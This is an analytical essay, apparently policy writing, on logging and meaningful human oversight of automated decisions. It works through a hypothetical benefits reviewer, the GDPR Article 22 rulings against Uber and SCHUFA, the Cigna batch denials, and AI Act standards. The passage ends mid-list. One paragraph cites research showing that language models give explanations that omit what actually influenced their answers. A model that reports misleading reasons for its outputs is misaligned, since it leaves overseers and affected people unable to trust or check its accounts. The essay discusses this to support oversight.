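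Another of Janssen's examples involves two AI agents in one firm. One is allowed to read confidential files about a planned takeover, and the other is allowed to send messages to the firm's traders. A log of permitted actions shows that one agent read the files and the other sent a message, but not whether the message used information from the files. The firm would also need a record of where the message's content came from. Even that record can miss the connection if a summary drops its sources or if an employee reads the information on one screen and types it into another.

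The firm could also define a breach more strictly, as any case in which the message would have been different if the first agent had read nothing. Nobody could tell from the record of a single run alone whether such a breach occurred, because the definition compares that run with a hypothetical one.

Janssen limits the argument to yes-or-no facts about particular events, which excludes fairness and robustness. Janssen argues that someone who wants to show that oversight was possible will need this kind of record, but does not claim that the AI Act requires it. Even a record with both features may be false or incomplete.

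The argument is close to true by definition, since Janssen's bare log omits, by assumption, the facts needed to answer the question. An inspector can also check other sources, such as the IT department's records. If those show that the reviewer lost her permission on Tuesday, the inspector can combine them with the log to answer the question. The practical questions are how often such records exist and whether the agency keeps them as long as the log.

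Janssen has planned an experiment that could test this. Three panels of experts will receive the same cases. The first panel will get only a log of actions, the second will also get information about where data came from, and the third will get all of this plus legal labels. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. Janssen had reported no results by July 2026.

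### Two entries for one suspended payment

A log entry for the benefits agency might look like this:

> 14 March 2028, 10:31:42. Claim 4471. User R3. Approved.

This shows that R3's account approved something about claim 4471. A fuller entry for the same click would record the circumstances:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal category | Suspension of a public benefit, which requires a reviewer's approval |
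| Output | Software version 5.2 flagged the claim at 09:12:07. Reason shown: "possible undeclared partner" |
| What R3 saw | Opened the file at 10:30:02. The screen showed the reason and the tenancy record. R3 did not open the landlord's letter of 2 March |
| What R3 could do | Cancel, suspend or refer. R3 had permission to cancel flags alone, valid from 4 January 2028 to 3 January 2029. The cancel function was working. The next payment was due on 17 March |
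| Workload | R3's 55th case of the day, with 195 waiting |
| Decision | Suspension approved at 10:31:42. Reason selected: "evidence supports flag" |
| Result | Payment system stopped the payment at 10:32:10 |

An inspector could see from the fuller entry that R3 had the authority and the means to keep the payment going, but approved the suspension after 100 seconds without opening a letter that might have mattered. The workload line suggests why R3 did this. The entry still can't show whether R3 read or understood what was on the screen, which is important when a court has to judge whether a person really made the decision.

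The line on permissions is easy to neglect. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A chart may show that R3 is a reviewer, but it doesn't show that R3 had permission to cancel flags on 14 March.

Phiri, Priem and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, for a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Priem argues that what the clinician saw, and whether intervention was possible, are lost unless the system records them at the time. That is a little too strong, because an agency that archives its software and case files can often recreate the screen. But without such a record, it can't establish which documents R3 opened or whether the cancel button was working.

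### What better logs cost

The fuller entry contains details of a claimant's private life and a minute-by-minute record of R3's work. If managers used it to rank reviewers by speed, they would encourage the hasty approvals that the log is supposed to reveal. Swiss data protection rules offer one model for limiting such use. Under a recommendation by the FDPIC, the Swiss data protection commissioner, logs of personal data processing must be kept for at least a year, separate from the system itself. Only people who check data protection or security may see them, and only for that purpose. The agency could similarly open its log to the inspectorate but not to R3's manager.

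Deleting personal data can also break a chain of hashes. One solution is to store the claimant's details separately and put only a commitment in the chain, which is a hash of the details combined with a random number. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the details and the random number, and the remaining entries still pass the check. Without the random number, if a field can contain only "partner" or "no partner", anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

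Long logs are usually harder to read than to store. At 5 kilobytes each, 1,000 fuller entries a day take up 5 megabytes. But if 50 AI agents each take 1,000 steps a day, someone who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 139 hours to read one day's log. Knight Capital's staff left even 97 emails largely unread. Janssen predicts that adding entries without labels or relations will help less and less. EU rules for financial firms, in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), require the level of detail in a log to match its purpose.

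Some information also takes the reviewer time to record. If R3 had to spend 20 seconds typing a reason for every decision, it would take a fifth of the time for each case, or 83 minutes a day. To save time without making approval the easier choice, the agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases and record the rest of the entry automatically.

Providers may object that detailed logs reveal trade secrets, such as the score at which the software flags a claim. Showing the logs to an inspector in confidence solves much of this problem. The 2026 amendments also let public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain records through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. Kroll and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof when even an inspector should not see the program. This is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without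 revealing why. The provider could keep the program secret and still prove that a particular decision came from the program it had committed to. Liability law governs what a court may conclude if a company withholds its logs.

The software's stated reason, "possible undeclared partner", may be the most misleading line in the fuller entry. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues showed that language models can give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, but didn't mention the pattern when explaining their choices.

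An inspector can partly test a stated reason by replaying the case. If the log preserves the software version, the inputs and any random settings, the inspector can remove the evidence of a partner and run the software again. If the flag disappears, that evidence made a difference. If the flag remains, the stated reason was not necessary, although it and another reason might each have been enough.

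Replay is harder when a single model does the whole task. In an October 2026 paper on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted that such systems can be difficult to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. The log should therefore label any explanation from the software as software-generated, so that nobody later mistakes it for an established cause.

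## Judging whether a person really made the decision

Even the fuller log entry for claim 4471 can't prove that reviewer R3 really made the decision, and in the EU the suspension's lawfulness can depend on whether R3 did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Organisations often argue that it doesn't apply because an employee took part, so courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as taking part.

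### What Article 22 restricts

According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based "solely" on automated data processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Stopping someone's benefit is such an effect. The decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

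Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities prevent an organisation from avoiding the article by having an employee click once, which a literal reading of "solely" would allow. Metikoš writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that under the guidelines the intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenne (2022) quotes another passage, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account.

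These guidelines leave many intermediate cases unresolved. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how much human involvement is required, and consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. The outcome can therefore depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

### The Uber drivers' case

Four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and sent each of them a message that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had done.

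Uber said that its software uses dozens of rules to look for fraud and alerts a specialised team in Kraków. The team investigates under internal protocols, and two employees must agree before Uber deactivates an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

However, the court had not tested Uber's account. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's. Gellert and colleagues still thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

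The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Accounts of the judgment identify several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes from the judgment.
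- It had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, and nothing showed that it had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.
- It gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make the block permanent.

The last gap comes from WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*. It gives the case the number of a companion judgment, 2023:796 instead of 2023:793, and presents the lower court's conclusion as the appeal court's ruling.

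The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which was undisputed, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview doesn't prove that a person made the decision, since an employee can listen and then do what the software recommends. But it can bring in information that the software didn't have, and the driver knows whether it took place, whereas nobody outside the company witnesses the deliberations of two employees in Kraków.

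The court found insufficient evidence of real review, but it did not find that the employees never read the files. Zwenneblog (2023) raises the possibility that the judgment partly reverses the burden of proof. If it does, that seems fair, because the company has the protocols, training records and logs, while the driver has only a two-line message.

Another judgment from 2021 shows the role of procedure even more clearly. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals of a different group of drivers as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore their accounts, after Uber did not appear to defend itself. Dutch courts thus found the decisions automated when Uber offered no defence, human when the drivers did not challenge Uber's version of events, and mostly automated once the drivers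 challenged it.

After the appeal, Uber said it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers. In October 2023 a court imposed €584,000 in penalties on Uber for not complying with the appeal ruling, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber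 had told drivers too little about this. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, but no court has ruled yet. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

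CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026), so the authority did not have to judge the quality of anyone's review. That makes the case easier than the one about the Kraków team, although the two sides still disagree about the facts of the permanent deactivations.

The finding on temporary blocks matters for the benefits agency because a suspended payment is also temporary. If the agency used a switch, so that suspensions took effect unless a reviewer cancelled them, and reviewers examined only 100 of the 1,000 flags, 900 claimants would lose a payment without anyone opening their files. On the Dutch authority's approach, those 900 decisions would be solely automated. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier,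 as saying that a human should have reviewed Uber's decisions "first".

A switch may therefore serve the AI Act's aim of reducing errors and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Similarly, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer can fulfil the AI Act's duties on automation bias through training and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

### When the score is already the decision

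SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. After a bank refused her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the law's protection would have a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not be covered by Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

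A human signature at the end of a process does not show who made the decision. However, the judgment gives no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores may have followed the scores without checking them, or it may have examined each applicant and found the score right.

At the benefits agency, the flag corresponds to the score and the reviewer to the bank. The parallel is imperfect because the agency both produces the flag and acts on it, so it cannot send the claimant to someone else for an explanation. A Dutch court considered a similar case in 2020, about a government system for detecting welfare fraud called SyRI. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court found a risk report had a significant effect on the person it concerned, though no legal effect. The court then decided the case on the human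 right to private life and left open whether Article 22 applied.

### Newer definitions of human involvement

Lawmakers have since tried to describe real involvement in the text of the law.

| Law | What the human must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Ministers may define what counts | Passed in 2025 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | In force since January 2026. Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
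| EU Platform Work Directive | Take every decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |

California's definition is the easiest to test, because an inspector can ask for separate evidence of knowledge, analysis and authority. It covers important decisions by businesses, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, so it would not apply to a public benefits agency.

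Besides changing the definition, the British law now generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the new framework is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement. Companies have an incentive to add a reviewer, because they don't owe the safeguards if they can show that a person was meaningfully involved, and a reviewer may cost less than a proper appeals process.

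The same incentive exists under Article 22 and in California. Metikoš regrets that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, because people also need an explanation when software plays a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. The Austrian authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

The Platform Work Directive largely removes this incentive for decisions about accounts by requiring a human to make them. Uber could not avoid this duty by pointing to a driver's consent or contract. The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish these staff for overriding decisions. The other definitions miss that a reviewer may have permission to overrule the software but expect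 trouble for doing so. However, the directive does not specify how much thought makes a decision human, so a court may still face the Kraków problem.

Article 22 may change. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes a restructuring that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and that was still a proposal in August 2026. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful and make clear that a contract can justify such a decision even if a person could have made it. It would keep the word "solely", which would still be difficult to interpret.

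### Indicators an inspector could check

The judgments and definitions point to much the same evidence. In July 2025 the Dutch authority published guidance on meaningful intervention, which covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. For R3 and claim 4471, an inspector could check the following:

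| Indicator | Evidence | Finding for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permissions on the day, and what happens to reviewers who cancel many flags | Could cancel the flag alone. Treatment by managers unknown |
| Competence | Qualifications, training, knowledge of the software's typical mistakes | The agency has to produce the records |
| Information seen | Documents opened, contact with the claimant | Saw the tenancy record but did not open the landlord's letter |
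| Time per case | Time stamps, compared with the time needed to read the file | 100 seconds |
| Reversal rate | Share of flags cancelled, compared with an independent estimate of errors | Says little without that estimate |

None of these laws sets a passing threshold for any of the indicators, so two inspectors with the same facts can disagree about whether R3 made the decision, unless the facts are extreme.

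A person may have the authority to overrule an automated system but add no information to its assessment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports an Australian case in which Uber Eats had removed a delivery rider whose customer rating had fallen below 85 per cent. Human employees with the power to decide otherwise had handled the case, but the workplace tribunal found that they had focused on the automated rating and had not considered the rider's view. It called this "illogical and arbitrary" and ordered the company to reactivate the account.

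### Time per case

The best-known figure for time spent per case comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna procedure called PxDx. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and company doctors sign off on refusals in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

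Cigna answered that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures by matching billing codes, and that nobody is denied care because the check takes place after treatment. This is a reasonable defence of automatic code-matching, but it does not explain what a doctor contributes in 1.2 seconds. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so if the check needs medical judgment, the doctors could not have exercised it. If it doesn't, Cigna could describe the refusals as automated.

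The agency's 100 seconds are harder to assess. Suppose a typical file contains 500 words. An adult reading at about 240 words a minute needs a little over two minutes, so R3 could not have read the whole file before deciding. But an experienced reviewer might know which page matters, and some flags are obviously right.

An average review time can also hide very short reviews. A reviewer could spend ten seconds on each of 230 files and 19 minutes on each of the other 20, and the average for the day would still be about 100 seconds. This might be a sensible way to divide the day, but a claimant whose file got ten seconds has a good argument that no person decided her case. An inspector therefore needs the time spent on each decision.

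### Why a low reversal rate proves nothing by itself

A reversal rate is easy to calculate, but like the share of an AI agent's requests that a programmer approves, it depends on the software as well as on the person checking it:

*reversal rate* = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

Here *w* is the share of flags that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong flags that reviewers cancel, and *f* is the share of correct flags that they cancel by mistake. Very different reviewers can produce the same rate, as these examples for 1,000 flags show:

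| Situation | Wrong flags | Wrong flags cancelled | Correct flags cancelled | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software, perfect reviewers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Agency's software, careless reviewers | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Agency's software, perfect reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Agency's software, reviewers who cancel one flag in 20 at random | 50 | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 5% |

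A target for reversals would make matters worse. If the law required the agency to reverse 5 per cent of flags, reviewers could comply by reversing every twentieth flag without reading it.

The rate at which reviewers cancel flags becomes informative once someone has independently estimated how many flags are wrong, for example by re-examining a random sample of files. Reviewers cannot have caught more wrong flags than they cancelled. If the sample suggests that 50 flags in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewers cancelled only five, they caught at most 10 per cent of the errors.

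Error detection measures how good reviewers' judgment is, but Article 22 depends on whether they exercised any judgment. A reviewer who reads every page, weighs the evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion has still made a decision.

A test closer to the legal question would check whether evidence outside the software's inputs changes the outcome. The inspectorate could prepare 200 fictitious claims flagged "possible undeclared partner" and add to half of them a landlord's letter showing that the supposed partner is a separate tenant. If the reviewers cancel 70 flags in the group with the letter and ten in the group without it, they are taking the letter into account. If they cancel about ten in each, the letter makes no difference, and the agency will struggle to show that its reviewers weigh anything besides the flag. The test concerns the reviewers as a group, so a court would still need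 the log and R3's own evidence to establish what R3 did with claim 4471.

*Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) makes the more basic objection that a system organisations expect to outperform humans must always count as solely automated, because people can hardly add meaningful input to it. This goes too far, because software may be more accurate than R3 over 1,000 cases and still have no information about the landlord's letter. But the objection is strong where the reviewer sees only the data the software has already processed.

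An agency that cannot show real human involvement can still act lawfully if parliament authorises automated suspensions with suitable safeguards. It could notify all 1,000 claimants, keep paying anyone who objects, and have the reviewers decide those cases. If 60 people objected each day, the four reviewers could spend 28 minutes on each. The 2018 paper warns that this later review also needs meaningful human input, or the claimant can challenge it on the same grounds. But if 20 of the 50 wrongly flagged claimants did not reply to their letters, they would lose their payments without anyone having looked at their files.

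## Approving a system before it is used

The Dutch courts examined Uber's reviewers only after the drivers had lost their accounts. Approval before use should find such defects before they harm anyone. For most software that decides about people, the EU leaves this check to the maker and relies on technical standards to make it strict. For vehicles, a public authority decides, and under the newest rules it mainly judges the maker's argument that the vehicle is safe.

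### From a legal requirement to a presumption

A harmonised standard normally comes about in six steps:

1. The AI Act sets a requirement, such as effective human oversight, in general terms.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to work out the details. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, logging, oversight and accuracy.
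3. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes a draft.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. After a successful enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission reviews the substance of the finished standard, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the Act accurately.
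6. From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority when a provider follows the standard. Suppose a standard allowed benefits software to send each reviewer at most 15 flags an hour. A provider that built in this limit could point to it, and an authority that thought 15 was too many would have to show why the system still breached the Act. Providers may design something else, but then they have to show that their own solution is good enough.

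Under Article 40, the presumption applies only "to the extent that" a standard covers the requirement (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu). For example, following a standard that covers only logging does not create a presumption that a system meets the oversight requirements.

### Who does the assessing

The agency's software is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For every use on that list except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system without any outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process matches the documentation. An inspectorate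 that wanted to watch reviewers use the software would have to arrange that separately.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, follow a different rule. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, it may either assess the system itself or use a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

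Harmonised standards are more useful to a maker of face recognition than to a maker of benefits software, because following them lets the face recognition maker avoid an outside assessment that the benefits software maker doesn't need anyway.

AI in products that already have a safety law, such as medical devices, goes through that law's assessment procedure. The European Union made clear in its 2026 amendments that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the maker to have an outside body assess it. If the product's law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, they may still do so only if they also apply standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The outside bodies that already assess such products, called notified bodies, may assess the AI too if their existing notification covered certain requirements. They must apply for designation under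 the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, including public benefits. It has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well self-assessment works, it will need to know how often self-assessed systems breach the Act, which it can't learn before the duties apply.

### Where the standards stand

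The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025 and gave them ten weeks. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that they missed the second deadline too.

The delay is one reason Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The Commission had wanted a flexible date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties would have started at most six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates.

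A flexible date would have spared providers from duties that nobody had yet explained in detail, but it would also have given companies with experts on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly. With fixed dates, a late standard no longer delays the law, although providers may have to comply with Article 14 from its wording alone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that Brussels has only gained time. That is true of oversight, since the amendments left Article 14 unchanged.

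By early December 2026, one standard, on quality management systems, had been adopted and cited. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives both dates. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the drafts, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the comment period for risk management.

| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
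| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adoption on 12 July 2026, citation on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026. German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft of May 2026. Final version due in May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
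| Computer vision accuracy | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a draft that passes its enquiry. The committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. ETUC's newsletter from November 2025 adds that the bodies also stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

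The shortcut could leave flaws in the first version of a standard. Suppose a claimants' group points out during the enquiry that the oversight draft sets no limit on reviewers' workload. If the draft passes anyway, the committee will consider the comment only for the second version, and only the Commission's review could still stop the first. Once the Commission has cited the first version, providers could rely on it until the second is ready. National bodies can still vote a draft down at the enquiry, as they did with the quality management draft in January 2026.

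The timetable is tight even with the shortcut. The Commission took three months to cite the quality management standard. If it takes as long with the logging standard, providers will get the cited text in August 2027, less than four months before the duties start. The Commission's request, as adopted in 2025, also expires on 28 February 2027, before the logging standard is due.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

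CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and critics object that they may end up deciding questions of fundamental rights. A seemingly technical figure, such as how many wrong suspensions a benefits system is allowed to cause, determines how often people lose money that the law gives them. It is much harder for claimants to follow or influence that decision when a committee of experts settles it in a technical document than when elected lawmakers debate it in public.

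The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the concern has reached the EU's own institutions. The inquiry followed a complaint from a group that had asked the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21, according to the Ombudsman's account.

Price is another obstacle. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so people can ask the EU institutions for access. The ruling helps claimants read finished standards, but it does not help them change drafts.

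Defenders of the system can point to several safeguards:

- The Commission's request requires the standards bodies to report on how they involved civil society and small companies, and how they ensured that the standards respect fundamental rights law.
- The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning.
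- The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite only part of it.
- If no suitable standard appears, the Commission can write common specifications itself, which give the same presumption.

These safeguards widen participation and give a public authority the final say on citation, but Commission officials only attend the drafting meetings and do not write the text. The emergency measure also weakens the public enquiry, because good comments may come too late to shape the first version.

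Keeping value judgements out of the standards would not solve the problem either. If a standard prescribes only a procedure, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each provider chooses its own acceptable error rate and then assesses itself against that rate. The agency would be better off if parliament set the maximum number of wrong suspensions and the standards bodies worked out how to measure them.

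### What a management certificate shows

A provider can also ask a certification body to examine how it manages its AI work. The best-known basis for this is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A certificate is evidence that, when the auditors visited, the provider had assigned clear responsibilities and was following its policies and its procedures for assessing risks and correcting mistakes.

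The certificate covers how a company makes decisions about risk, not whether a particular product works. The maker of the agency's software could hold it even if one flag in twenty is wrong and reviewers miss nearly half of those errors, as long as the company had identified the risk, assigned someone to manage it and recorded why it accepted what remained. The claimant needs to know how many mistakes get through, and an auditor would not learn that from these records.

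The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act, so the European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 to match the Act's quality management duty. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the organisation. It is the only standard the Commission has cited, so a provider can currently rely on a standard for how it organises its work, but not for logging or oversight.

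Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain, because Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements on the system itself, and the quality management duty is in a different section of the Act. Before the standard was cited, Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" confer the presumption.

Management certificates do have one advantage over product tests. A test result applies to the version tested, while a good procedure for testing changes is still useful after the next update.

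### Updates and learning

Software usually changes after it is assessed. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will use the new version. Broadly, this is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

For systems that keep learning after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. How much protection this exemption leaves depends on how specific the description is. "The provider will retrain the model monthly to improve it" would cover almost anything, whereas a promise that no more than 6 per cent of the retrained model's flags will be wrong sets a limit that an inspector can check.

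Small changes can add up. If each monthly update adds half a percentage point to the share of wrong flags, someone who compares each version only with the previous one will see only a slight change. After ten updates, however, the share will have risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the software will produce 100 wrong flags a day instead of 50. The provider therefore has to compare every version with the one it originally assessed.

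The inspectorate could use its monthly re-examination of 400 random flags to detect a rise in the error rate. It would find about 20 wrong flags at the original error rate and about 40 at double that rate. If it demanded a new assessment whenever it found 29 or more, it would raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months and catch a doubling about 98 per cent of the time. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for several months.

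The Act's transitional rules may also discourage updates. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public bodies have to comply by August 2030, but recruitment software that only private employers use has no such deadline. Its provider could avoid the new duties by leaving a mediocre design alone, while a competitor that made a major improvement would have to comply in full.

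A change by the deployer can also make an approval out of date. If the agency doubles its reviewers' caseload, the software stays the same and the provider's assessment remains valid, but the reviewers may catch far fewer mistakes.

### How vehicle approval differs

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains detailed requirements that also serve as test criteria. Writing such requirements is harder for a system that handles all the driving, because nobody can list every situation it may meet. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum therefore approved a different kind of framework for fully automated driving.

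These UN rules consist of two texts. Draft UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries have to write the global technical regulation into their own law before it binds anyone.

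Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Their simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria. After release, manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles' performance and reporting on it.

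The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody inside such a vehicle can take over driving in the usual way, so its approval depends much more on the system's own ability to reach a safe state.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July still lists it as a draft and gives countries six months to object, although UN News reported in June that it would take effect in roughly a month. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it doesn't intend to apply the regulation on that date, will not be bound by it when it enters into force.

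It is important that authorities judge safety cases in the same way, because countries recognize foreign approvals. If one authority accepts weak arguments, its approvals may still be valid in other countries. The forum's experts are working on a guidance and interpretation document, which may reduce differences in how authorities judge these cases.

### A safety case for the benefits software

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. The provider and the agency could write one together for the benefits software.

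Their claim might be that, on an average day with 1,000 flags, fewer than seven claimants lose a payment to which they are entitled. The argument is that this can happen only if the software wrongly flags someone and then either the reviewer misses the mistake or the override fails. They would need evidence on all three:

- Inspectors re-examined 1,000 random flags and found 50 wrong ones. This puts the true share at no more than 6.3 per cent, or 63 wrong flags a day.
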